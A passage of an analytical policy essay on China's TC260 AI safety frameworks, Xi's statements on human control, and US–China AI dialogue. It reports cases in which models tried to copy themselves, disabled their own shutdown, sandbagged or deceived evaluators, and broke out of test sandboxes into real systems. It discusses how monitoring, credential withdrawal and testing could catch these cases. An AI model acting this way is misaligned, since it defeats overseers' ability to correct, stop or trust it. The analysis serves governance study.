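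Suppose a laboratory is testing a new model before release. Without being told to, the model tries to copy its parameters to an outside server and give itself wider access to the laboratory's computers. These are early forms of the behaviour that the framework's entry on loss of control describes. The laboratory wants to know which of the five levels applies.

If a model tries to copy itself in a laboratory before release, its application scenario can't be graded because it has no application yet. Its scale would put it at the lowest level because it has no users. Its level of intelligence may put it at a high level, but that criterion measures capability rather than the alarming behavior. The two don't necessarily go together, since a fairly weak model can try to copy itself and a very capable one might never do so.

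The laboratory would also have to combine the three results. If the highest factor decides, the model could be rated an extremely serious risk. If the factors count equally, it could be rated low or moderate, since two of the three give no reason for concern. Neither SESEC nor Sheehan and Singer describe a rule for this, and Sheehan and Singer call the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". On these accounts, the laboratory couldn't tell which level its model belonged to, and two laboratories could defensibly grade identical behaviour at opposite ends of the scale.

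The scheme is defensible because it is meant for regulators of particular sectors to adapt to their own fields, and a health or transport ministry does need to know where AI is in use and by how many people. Grading the level of intelligence could also help with loss of control. If a model's abilities leapt, its grade on that factor should rise too, even before it had users or a purpose. But this would require a way to measure the leap. The framework calls for an AI safety assessment system, and Sheehan and Singer caution that the science of such measurement is still immature, in China and elsewhere.

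To cover the laboratory's case, the grading scheme would need a fourth factor for dangerous behaviour or abilities found in testing. The scheme might place any model that tries to replicate itself or resist shutdown at one of the top levels, whatever its use. The framework already lists self-replication as a danger, so the drafters would only have had to copy the wording from the list of risks into the grading scheme.

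The grades may come to matter more than the framework's voluntary status suggests. Wen, speaking about the 2026 version, told 央视新闻 that regulators could use the framework as a ruler for measuring companies. The formal grading standard that TC260 set out to draft could give the grades more weight. SESEC translates its title as "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application". If the standard keeps to that title, it will grade applications, so a model that misbehaves in a laboratory before anyone has found a use for it will have no grade.

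## Loss of control in the 2026 version

TC260 released the 2026 version on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's cybersecurity week in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The new version adds an entry to the inherent risks on models whose "behaviour deviates from expectations". The entry covers conduct such as a model trying to copy itself during testing, which had no clear place in the 2025 version.

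The older scenario, in which AI breaks away from human control altogether, remains among the derivative risks. The two entries describe an early and a late stage of the same problem. The earlier versions concentrated on the late stage, so an official could reasonably treat loss of control as a future problem, which is much harder to do under the 2026 text.

### A flaw in present-day models

The new entry, 2.1.1(d), describes a model that breaks rules to finish a task or reach a goal. It may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safety protections. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

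The 2024 sentence about AI seizing control already mentioned taking outside resources. The 2026 entry leaves out self-awareness and adds a reason for the conduct, which the 2024 sentence lacked. A model can take extra permissions because they make its task easier, without any desire for power, and engineers can try to reproduce this behaviour in a test. The entry also covers deception, which the first framework left out.

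The 2026 version, like the first, groups its technical measures by class of risk, so the entry's position affects which measures apply to it. A model that deceives its testers now falls under the measures for inherent risks, where a reader would expect to find duties for developers, who are best placed to fix it. Escape from human control falls under the measures for derivative risks. That class also covers effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and its measures take up about a page of the Chinese text, which is short for that range of risks, though page counts are a crude guide.

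### The reported cases

A box beside the new entry describes three kinds of cases from industry reports. Two of them, models that disabled their own shutdown and models that underperformed or hid what they had done in tests, appeared earlier as examples of the terms. In the third and most serious kind, some models tried to improve their test scores by using weaknesses or configuration mistakes in the test environment to break out of isolation, and then intruded into real systems outside.

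The 2026 version concludes that safety constraints may fail and that models may evade human intervention and abuse system permissions. It also describes this behaviour as a new challenge to the validity of safety tests. This matters because much of China's AI regulation depends on testing a model before release.

The box provides little evidence about AI because it doesn't name any models or companies, describe the tests, or indicate how often the conduct occurred. Those details affect how alarming a case is. For example, a model that ignores a shutdown request because its instructions stressed finishing the job is less worrying than one that does so in ordinary use. The box does qualify its claims about the first two kinds of conduct by attributing them to "individual models" (个别模型).

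The box is better evidence of what worries Chinese regulators. On 1 September, two weeks before the release, the senior CAC official Wang Lihong warned of frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real production systems, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Her warning closely resembles the third case, which suggests that the regulator itself shared the concern, not just a few academics on the drafting team.

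### Alignment in training

Entry 2.1.1(b), two entries earlier, covers unreliable safety mechanisms. Its first sentence attributes the problem to insufficient safety alignment during training, which leaves a model unable to "internalise" (内化) safety rules. A developer can block a model's dangerous answers with a filter, but a model that has internalised a rule would follow it without the filter, including in situations the filter's designers didn't foresee. This is close to what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

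The rest of the entry criticizes closed models because their makers design the safety mechanisms alone, with opaque rules that outsiders find hard to audit and users can't adjust. It also warns that people may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open models, and that developers have no way to repair every copy. This is a candid admission for a Chinese document, since Outlook India reports that Chinese developers increasingly promote open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. But stripping the safeguards from a model is misuse, which needs a different remedy from misalignment, where the model never learned them.

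The entry on training data, 2.1.3(a), uses "alignment" in a third sense. According to the entry, false or biased data affect the alignment of a model's values, causing it to give inaccurate answers or even produce illegal information. Alignment in this sense concerns content risk, so a Chinese developer who reports progress on "value alignment" may mean that its chatbot has stopped repeating forbidden claims. That would be little evidence of whether the chatbot would obey a shutdown command.

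The 2026 version doesn't connect poor alignment in entry (b) with the misbehaviour in entry (d), although one is a plausible cause of the other. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese safety firm Fangcun AI, explains how this could happen in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*. He says reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, can lead it to strategies its developers never anticipated. Where the rules are clear, people regard such a strategy as a gain in ability, but in the real world the same inventiveness may lead the model to break limits people have set. Dong concludes that alignment during training can't be enough, and that models also need outside monitoring while they run.

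His account makes the problem harder than entry (b) suggests. "Insufficient" alignment sounds like something more effort would fix. But if the training that makes a model good at tasks also teaches it to get around obstacles, a developer has to deal with both effects at once and may have a commercial reason to prioritize task performance.

### Attacks that nobody ordered

The 2026 version adds a group of three application risks on cybersecurity. The first concerns people who use AI to attack networks, and the second concerns defences that fail to keep up. In the third, 2.2.3(c), there is no human attacker. An agent with a legitimate task oversteps the rules, forms an intention to attack on its own, and carries out the attack. The 2026 version warns that, in severe cases, this could cause a large-scale incident without warning.

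The word "legitimate" (正当) separates this entry from misuse. The user asks for something ordinary, perhaps a better test result or access to a file, and the agent treats another organisation's security as an obstacle. Most cybersecurity policy is designed for an adversary whom a state can identify, deter or prosecute, but here neither the user nor the developer sought an attack.

A second box explains how this becomes possible. Models have become much better at writing code and planning long tasks, while users and companies let agents access networks and files and run programs. If isolation, real-time monitoring and limits on the model's behaviour are all inadequate, abnormal reasoning can lead directly to real operations, whereas in a chatbot it would only produce a bad answer. The framework adds that in research and testing, advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step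 attacks and broken through the limits of their test environments.

A model that breaks out of a test and enters a real system fits two entries in different classes. This makes sense because the developer needs to know why the model did it, and the company whose system it entered needs to know how to keep it out. But it makes the number of entries an even worse guide to the drafters' priorities than it was in 2025.

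### Self-improvement and catastrophic risk

According to the preface to the 2026 version, AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models and algorithms learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next generation, so each round may come faster than the last. The preface calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what people can foresee and control.

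The 2025 version warned of a sudden leap in intelligence without describing how it might happen. Recursive self-improvement is a possible mechanism, and a government could in principle watch for it by asking developers how much of their research AI systems do. The 2025 version presented the leap as a possibility, whereas the 2026 preface describes the acceleration as already visible.

The preface's response is much weaker than its warning. It calls for vigilance without requiring developers to report anything or specifying what officials should measure. Dong at Fangcun is more practical. He expects that if AI takes a larger part in developing its successors, safety supervision may have to extend from a system's use to its development. That would be a big step for Chinese regulators, whose existing controls on generative AI concentrate on services offered to the public.

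The opening of the section on principles contains a second commitment, to "actively research" consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks (灾难性风险). It doesn't define the term, which could equally cover a pandemic started with AI's help or a system that escapes control. "Consensus" probably means international consensus, since the fourth principle calls for a widely agreed global framework and names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a place to work towards one. The commitment is to research these norms, not to adopt them. The same sentence also calls innovation and development the "primary task", and still omits controllability from the qualities it lists as goals for China's AI ecosystem.

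Controllability is stronger in the fifth principle, whose 2026 wording covers much of the range between ordinary product risks and threats to human survival. It gives agents' "behavioural loss of control" as an example of a prominent risk, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. Danger to human survival and development now appears in the first principle, among the risks that call for prompt action. Officials therefore no longer have to argue that a misbehaving agent threatens humanity in order to act on it.

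### The duties in the agent appendix

The longest of the three appendices, at about nine pages of the Chinese text, is a risk management framework for agents. OhmyNews describes its main duties, which follow an agent through its working life:

1. The organisation gives each agent a unique identity. Its records can then show which agent did what, and another program will find it harder to pose as that agent.
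2. It grants the agent only the permissions it needs. Computer security specialists call this the principle of least privilege.
3. A person approves high-risk operations before the agent carries them out.
4. When the organisation retires the agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials, the keys and passwords that let it into other systems, and clears any processes still running.

OhmyNews compares this to personnel management, from hiring and delegation to approvals and departure, and concludes that the unit of governance has moved from the model to the actor. The comparison fits. For example, if a company used an agent to order spare parts, these rules would give the agent its own login instead of a manager's. It could read price lists and draft orders but couldn't open the payroll, and someone would have to approve large payments. If the company changed supplier and the agent's job ended,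 its access would end too.

These duties address the four entries on agents in the list of risks. The entries mostly concern ordinary faults and attacks, including stolen credentials, excessive permissions, misunderstood instructions, poisoned tools and corrupted memory. One mentions "goal hijacking", which is usually a form of misuse rather than misalignment, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page.

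Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed by 央视新闻, explains the separate treatment of agents in similar terms. He says that since late 2025 large models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, and that what agents do in virtual space now affects the physical world. His reason for the new category is the reach of agents' actions, and by this reasoning the appendix would be needed even if every agent were perfectly aligned.

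Least privilege and approval for high-risk operations would still help against a misaligned agent, though unevenly. Least privilege limits the damage an agent can do with the access it was given, but the models in the first box used flaws in their surroundings to get access that nobody had given them. Requiring approval for high-risk operations is a clearer rule than the 2025 call for human control at "critical stages", and it would spare a supervisor from checking hundreds of trivial steps. However, it depends on someone classifying operations correctly in advance, and an agent might reach a dangerous result through a series of steps that each look harmless.

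The last duty, withdrawing credentials, is the most useful against an agent that resists shutdown. A model may be able to rewrite a shutdown script on the computer where it runs, but restoring a credential that another system has cancelled would be much harder, unless the model can also access the system that issues credentials. Withdrawing credentials therefore meets part of the condition that the 2025 stop button left open, that the control should act on something the AI system can't alter. It would work best if organisations were ready to do it in an emergency as well as at a planned retirement, though they can only retire the agents they know about.

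None of these duties would expose a model that hides its abilities during an evaluation. Such a model can have a registered identity and modest permissions, and ask for approval whenever the rules require it.

### How close the text comes to misalignment

The new entry describes misalignment as defined here. It covers deception, concealment, unauthorised access and refusal of instructions, all without a malicious user. The title of the first box, on the risk of unintended autonomous behaviour (非预期自主行为), is close to a definition of misalignment.

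Researchers often use the word more narrowly, for the more worrying case of a model that has acquired a wrong goal. In entry (d) and the cyberattack entry, the model is usually pursuing the goal the user set, but by the wrong means. Cheating to get a higher test score is a simple example. A harder case is a model that behaves well throughout training and testing so that it can later pursue a different goal. Entry (d) would cover the visible signs of this, such as deceiving evaluators, but its explanation, that the model is trying to complete a task, wouldn't fit.

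The framework's narrower explanation lets officials accept that models cheat to finish tasks without first settling whether a model can have goals of its own, which engineers and philosophers still dispute. But someone who believes that misbehaviour always serves the assigned task may expect better instructions to fix it, and would stop looking for problems once the model's conduct appeared to match the task.

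The 2026 version also leaves the stages unconnected. Flawed training appears in one entry, rule-breaking in another, self-directed attacks in the application class, and escape from human control in the derivative class. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, a summary of the AI safety organisation's policy work, describes a taxonomy that puts such events under one heading and divides them into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. TC260's entries could be ordered in much the same way, from misbehaviour to escape. This would help a regulator see misbehaviour as a possible warning of escape, whereas the arrangement by class makes them look like separate problems for separate departments.

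### Specific duties and missing tests

The measures for agents have become more specific. An inspector could check whether each agent has its own identity, whether its permissions exceed its job, whether a person approved its riskier actions, and whether its credentials still work after it is retired. The emergency controls of 2024 included nothing as definite to check. The agent measures support OhmyNews's description of the new version as a practical manual.

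The case is weaker for the grading of risks. The second principle still uses the three factors from 2025, which left it unclear how to grade the risk from a misbehaving model in a laboratory. The Chinese text adds "and other dimensions" (等维度) after the three, so dangerous conduct could count as a fourth. OhmyNews also reports detailed rules for each industry, which may help a hospital or a power company but not the developer of an unreleased model.

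According to OhmyNews, the new version also sets conditions for entering regulatory sandboxes in particular fields and for exempting participants from liability. These sandboxes are supervised trials of new products under relaxed rules, largely unrelated to the isolated environments that models broke out of in the boxed cases.

Testing is the weakest point, as one official partly admits. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, which helped draft the framework, told 央广网 that regular professional testing urgently needs to be developed for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Guardrail tests might catch some of the conduct in entry (d), but tests for contaminated data and backdoors look for tampering by outsiders. Wang's list doesn't include deception or resistance to shutdown, although his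 institution had just helped publish a box about both.

Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, another of the drafting bodies, described the intended system in the same report. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would review them and make spot checks. Tests would run throughout an AI system's life, and their content and scenarios would change with the technology. Changing the scenarios is the most promising part, because a model may recognise a familiar test more easily than a new one. The three layers of checking protect well against a company that hides a bad result, but they help much less if the model itself produces a misleadingly good one, since all three parties could run sound tests and still be misled.

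Companies also have little commercial reason to go beyond what regulators check. Wen argues that following the framework will earn them the trust of consumers and users. That may be true of visible features, such as a request for approval before a payment. But customers can't tell whether a developer tested its model for deception before release, so developers are unlikely to benefit commercially from such testing.

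## What Chinese leaders and officials say about human control of AI

Developers have little commercial reason to test a model for deception, so the pressure would have to come from the state. In China, a phrase in a speech by Xi Jinping carries more political weight than anything TC260 publishes, because ministries plan around it and companies read it for hints of future rules. Since 2023, Xi and other senior figures have often called for AI to stay under human control or to be "controllable", but they have rarely explained what it would mean for AI to escape that control.

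### From the 2023 initiative to the 2025 action plan

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum on 18 October 2023, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The ministry's official English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), mentions "unpredictable risks" and asks research and development bodies to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This wording predates the 2024 and 2025 frameworks, although a Reuters report in Singapore's Straits Times presents human control as a concern that reached China's top-level messaging after them.

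The initiative's sentence on human control also asks for explainable models, accurate data, and technology that people can review, monitor and trace. It doesn't describe AI resisting anyone, so it doesn't cover the third sense of *shikong*. It gives the duty to developers, who are best placed to carry it out. The 2024 framework, which TC260 presented as a way to implement the initiative, instead placed its clearest demand for human control on customers in key sectors.

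The next two texts came from the party leadership and were vaguer. In July 2024 the Central Committee's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the direction of reform for years ahead, called for a system of AI safety supervision (人工智能安全监管制度). The phrase could equally mean security supervision, because *anquan* covers both, and it does not mention human control. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session, where the party's top leaders hear from an expert and then from him, that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". He also called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, which would be as useful against fraud or a data leak as against a runaway system.

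On 26 July 2025 the World AI Conference in Shanghai released an action plan for global AI governance. Digital Watch's translation, *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as an international public good. The plan's principles mention control only in the stock phrase "safe and controllable". At the conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and, according to Geopolitechs, cited Xi's view that AI was on the verge of explosive growth. As reported, Li's speech did not connect this growth with a danger like the sudden leap in machine intelligence that TC260 warned of seven weeks later.

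### Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi warned of loss of control at another Politburo study session in January 2026, in a discussion of future technologies in general. His first known use of the term for AI in particular came that July, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank. Her comment appears in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments from DigiChina, a Stanford University project.

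Xi Jinping addressed human control of AI in two sentences of his speech at the opening of the 2026 World AI Conference on 17 July. In the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), the first comes in the second of four "observations", where Xi calls for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end, he says that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Press reports said he wanted AI to "always remain under human control", which differs from the official English wording but means the same thing.

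Neither sentence describes anything an AI system might do, such as copying itself, deceiving its testers or resisting shutdown, all of which appear in at least one version of the framework. Xi mentions human control alongside misuse, and loss of control alongside the speed of AI's progress. Loss of control could mean a system that no one can stop, or governments failing to keep up with the technology.

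Arcesati thinks the first meaning is more likely, though she doubts that China's leaders worry about alignment the way AI safety researchers do. One reason for doubt is an essay that the party's top theory journal published the day before the speech. In her reading, the essay's idea of human control includes preserving human judgment, subjectivity and power. People could lose all three by relying too heavily on machines that work as intended.

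The speech also shows that the leadership and the standards body adopt each other's wording. Xi asked for attention to "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), which are two of the three classes in TC260's 2025 framework, so the phrase probably came from the standards body. The fifth principle of the 2026 framework, in turn, repeats Xi's sentence of two months earlier almost item for item. A TC260 drafter could hardly leave out the leader's formula, so the principle is better evidence that officials must now use the formula than of what the drafters themselves think.

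Xi's first observation encourages open source, which conflicts with human control because a developer cannot recall a model that anyone can download. His speech didn't address this conflict. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China concluded in DigiChina that China isn't ready to abandon open source, but she expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what developers may release. If she is right, those rules will be a better guide than the speech to what Xi meant by control.

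### The regulator, the spy chief and the diplomats

The most specific official warning came from Wang Lihong of the CAC, who spoke on 1 September 2026 about models that break out of sandboxes. Engineers can test for such breakouts, which require no human attacker. Wang was describing the early stages of AI escaping control, and she speaks for a body that can write binding rules, so her warning deserves more weight than a general phrase from someone more senior.

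In an article of 13 September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber among the advanced American models that could seriously threaten the country's critical information infrastructure. He called for comprehensively strengthening AI security, the Singapore broadcaster Channel NewsAsia reports. His concern was *anquan* in the sense of protection against enemies. American models might also enter Chinese systems without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the report doesn't attribute that argument to Chen.

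China's diplomats have mostly discussed AI in relation to law and military affairs. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation. In September Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN, urged caution over military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race, according to the Straits Times.

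The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun came closer to the subject on 15 September, when reporters asked him about warnings from American AI researchers. According to ETV Bharat, he wanted governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent [AI] from getting out of control". His sentence follows the end of Xi's Shanghai speech almost clause by clause. Both cover the speed of AI's advance, developing AI "for the positive, for good", better regulation and loss of control, in that order. Guo was repeating Xi's line, so his remark shouldn't count as an independent sign of concern.

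### Diplomacy or instructions for home

Chinese officials' statements about human control are more likely to turn into rules if they are aimed mainly at China's own bureaucracy than if they are meant mainly to impress foreigners, which wouldn't require anyone in China to act on them.

There is a good case that diplomacy is a motive, beginning with the framework's official English text and its link to the Global AI Governance Initiative. Xi launched that initiative in front of foreign leaders. Five days later, China's ambassador to the UN sent a letter asking for it to be circulated as a General Assembly document (China's Mission to the UN, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The text contains complaints about countries that use "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", a clear reference to American export controls.

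The Shanghai speech fits this reading even better. Right after asking for human control, Xi objects to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, then offers developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes. In *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, written for the German broadcaster DW, Vaid (2026) described the speech as a vision of AI diplomacy to challenge American dominance. Writing in DigiChina, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests that as Chinese models close the gap with American ones, China's leaders gain more from showing foreign audiences that they have the same worries. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or merely opportunistic.

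Sheehan and Singer disagree, citing the 2025 framework's domestic launch and the Chinese standards that followed the first version. They accept that the framework has an international role as an example for other countries to follow, but don't think it prepares for any specific agreement.

The history of the 2023 initiative supports them, even though the other side relies on it. In early November 2023, about two weeks after Xi announced the initiative, TC260 held one of its standards weeks. SESEC reports that Gao Lin, director of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, proposed there that the initiative should guide the development of standards and feature in international exchanges. A text that Xi had presented to foreign leaders was thus also proposed as guidance for Chinese engineers, so a document's link to the initiative can't show that its audience is foreign.

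Xi also warned of loss of control at a Politburo session in January 2026, with no foreigners present, which suggests that such warnings are not purely diplomatic. However, the authorities usually publish a summary of these sessions. The framework seems intended mainly for domestic use and the Shanghai speech mainly for foreign audiences. Even so, Chinese officials will have to show that they acted on the speech.

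### State media on American calls to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of three American companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Chinese state newspapers attacked them within days. Channel NewsAsia reports that the Global Times described Anthropic's appeal as a "Cold War playbook", meant to curb China's AI through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies. On 14 September China Daily accused the three companies of a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared them to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The same day Guo, speaking for the foreign ministry, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

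The attacks are consistent with the official concern that AI might escape control, since one can share that concern and still think a rival's remedy is self-serving. The Global Times argued that excluding China would increase "risks of loss of control in global AI development". China Daily's complaint that a safety framework without China "is not quite global" implies that a global framework would be worth having.

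The suspicion also has some basis, because a slowdown among the leaders in AI would tend to preserve their lead. On the day of the China Daily editorial, President Trump made the opposite complaint, that China would benefit from efforts to restrict AI. Trump probably meant American restraint that China would ignore, while China Daily probably meant American rules that China would be subject to.

Guo's two answers differ more in tone than in logic. On Monday he treated talk of danger as fearmongering, but on Tuesday he wanted safeguards to stop AI getting out of control. He presented the danger on Tuesday as a reason for multilateral governance under the UN, where China has more influence than it has over three American executives.

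The Chinese statements contain no proposals about the pace of AI development. Regulators have held products back before. In 2023 companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, then released many of them that August. But that delay affected public launches, and a model could escape human control in the laboratory before it is launched. Officials who expected that to happen soon would presumably want a way to delay training. Instead, since early 2026, the government has pushed for AI in every industry. Its officials seem to regard loss of control as a real problem that safeguards can handle while development continues at full speed.

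### The dialogue with the United States

A week after the editorials, the two governments held their first dialogue on AI, as part of trade talks in New York and Washington on 20–23 September. Vice-premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, lead it. China's commerce ministry listed AI seventh of the talks' ten results, between financial services and an extension of the tariff truce. A ministry spokesperson promised to continue the contact under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue has powerful leaders, but economic officials run it rather than the CAC, and a trade dispute could easily interrupt it.

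Xi and Trump endorsed the arrangement during Xi's state visit that week. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives its purpose as exchanging views on "AI-related risks and benefits", with another round in November and a separate communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also claimed that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, but the Chinese foreign ministry kept "AI". The stated purpose is broad enough that the two sides could meet for years without discussing loss of human control, despite the American name.

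Both sides have suggested that they will discuss it. Bessent mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents as a possible topic, along with the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports. On the Chinese side the fullest account is Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from a social media account tied to the state broadcaster, which spoke to people close to the Chinese negotiators. It lists three directions for the November round:

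1. The two sides could agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including which model behaviours count as severe loss of control (严重失控).
2. They could settle the reporting of incidents in which a model goes out of control or escapes (失控、逃逸). This would cover which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report.
3. They could place AI within wider US–China exchanges, with full Chinese participation and a hearing for other countries.

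The first direction would fill a gap in China's framework, whose three grading factors don't make clear how to grade a model that misbehaves in the laboratory. The second refers to models "escaping", which is more direct than anything in Xi's speech. An account with these connections is unlikely to have invented the agenda, though the post isn't a government position.

An incident channel would matter most when one side has to decide whether it is under attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, asks how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that agents inside its infrastructure weren't a deliberate attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need a domestic system that requires its big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to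 agree on a threshold for telling each other. In mid-November observers were still asking whether the agreement even defined an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions and that AI shouldn't authorise major operations by itself, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither government has explained how it would check compliance. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry instead spoke of preventing AI security risks and keeping the technology under human control, without mentioning military limits. Bessent's version concerns commanders who delegate decisions to AI that follows their instructions. The Chinese version could also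 cover AI that acts against instructions, but it contains no commitment that anyone could verify.

The two governments set the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. Bessent had said earlier that month that he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Three days before the meeting, Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business publication Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. For loss of control, this is a better subject than the incident channel, which helps only after something has gone wrong. It would be awkward for Beijing, because China's own pre-release checks have concentrated on content, so its negotiators would be asking American companies for tests that Chinese regulators don't clearly require.

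## What Chinese experts and surveys say

Chinese ministers and diplomats keep close to Xi's wording, so their statements are weak evidence of how much experts worry about losing control of AI. Academics can speak more freely, and they disagree. Some read the 2025 framework as making threats to human survival a concern of Chinese policy. Others think talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, or helps American hawks.

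### Two commentaries on the 2025 framework

In November 2025 Jiang reported on two expert commentaries. In one, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the framework's turn towards human control a "major leap" in governance logic. He said its aim was to hold the bottom line on national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. In Chinese political language, a bottom line is a minimum that officials must defend whatever else happens. Wang added human survival to the state's usual security concerns, but officials could work on national security and social stability for years without addressing it.

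The second commentator, Hong Yanqing, is a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who specialises in cybersecurity. He described the new fifth principle as a guard against runaway risks to human survival, which closely paraphrases the principle itself. In Jiang's report, Hong gave no example of such a risk and did not say how likely it is. He did give examples when he argued that the framework matches international practice, but they were the measures on labelling, tracing and deepfake detection, which all deal with content risk.

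Jiang found Wang's commentary on the CAC's website and does not mention where Hong's appeared. The CAC had guided the drafting of the framework that Wang was praising. A scholar writing in that setting is unlikely to call the document inadequate, so Wang's approval is weak evidence that it is adequate. His emphasis is slightly more informative, because the CAC was willing to let officials and companies read that the framework protects humanity's long-term survival, when a commentary about labelling would have been safer. But the CAC may also have published commentaries with other emphases, and publishing an opinion does not commit a regulator to acting on it.

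Commentators and drafters overlapped even more in 2026. 央广网 attributed much of its report on the new version to "experts" and named three people. Two of them, Wang Zhiwei and Li Yangchun, work for drafting bodies. When Li said that China's approach gave the world a "pragmatic reference" for AI safety governance, he was in part assessing his own institution's work. The third, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, a trade body, talked about collecting case studies, passing on incident notices and drafting standards. None of the three discussed AI escaping human control. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng, who has no stated link to the drafting bodies, didn't discuss it either when 央视新闻 asked him what was new.

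### Warnings from Tsinghua and the Central Party School

Senior Chinese academics signed a stronger warning before the first framework existed. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2024), published in the American journal *Science* in May 2024, listed "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" alongside large-scale social harms and malicious uses. Three Tsinghua professors co-wrote it: Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Zhang Ya-Qin; and Xue Lan, who heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance, which also published a full Chinese translation. Their co-authorship is better evidence of what they believe than a commentary on a government website, because they had no Chinese framework to endorse at the time. It shows that they accepted the paper's list of dangers, though each of them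 might rank those dangers differently.

The institute's deputy head, Liang Zheng, used the same vocabulary more loosely. In Tsinghua's summary of his China Daily article, *梁正：中国正在塑造人工智能治理机制* (2025), he urges countries to cooperate so that AI benefits humanity and does not go out of control (*shikong*). The summary also describes AI as nearing a "technological singularity", the point at which machine intelligence would surpass human understanding. But the dangers listed are deepfakes, fraud and autonomous weapons. People direct the first two, and the third depends mostly on what armies choose to deploy.

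Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, asks in the policy journal article *从二阶防控到四阶规避* how China can avoid an AI "Chernobyl". He argues that a small error can grow into a disaster before anyone corrects it, because people and machines cannot follow each other's reasoning and automated systems act too fast for people to step in. He sees little use in punishing someone afterwards, when the damage is done and responsibility is spread over many people, so he concludes that safeguards must come first. Since people cannot predict how AI will develop, he wants rules that treat the worst case, in which AI breaks out of human control and brings down social order, as certain to happen.

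Some of his proposals are more precise than the framework TC260 issued three months later. He wants critical systems to have a physical cut-off that is independent of the software, like the relay that trips a power line. The framework's stop button needed the same independence, but the framework did not specify it. He would also put any model that can write code by itself in a high-risk class with monthly audits, whatever its use. A developer could apply that rule to an unreleased model, which TC260's grading by application handles badly. But the rule would also cover nearly every general-purpose model now on sale, so the audits would have to be either very numerous or very shallow.

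Treating the worst case as certain justifies any precaution. Weng proposes lifelong liability for developers, a mechanism that would freeze similar systems worldwide when one country finds an extreme risk, and a group of people living entirely apart from AI so that it could never learn how they think. He borrowed this last idea from the Chinese science-fiction series *The Three-Body Problem*. Most of his actual cases are a misdiagnosis, a car that brakes for no reason or a flash crash on a stock exchange, and the system does not resist anyone in any of them. A student's article has little authority, but it does show that someone at the party's own academy can write about AI escaping control without embarrassment.

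### The case against the nuclear analogy

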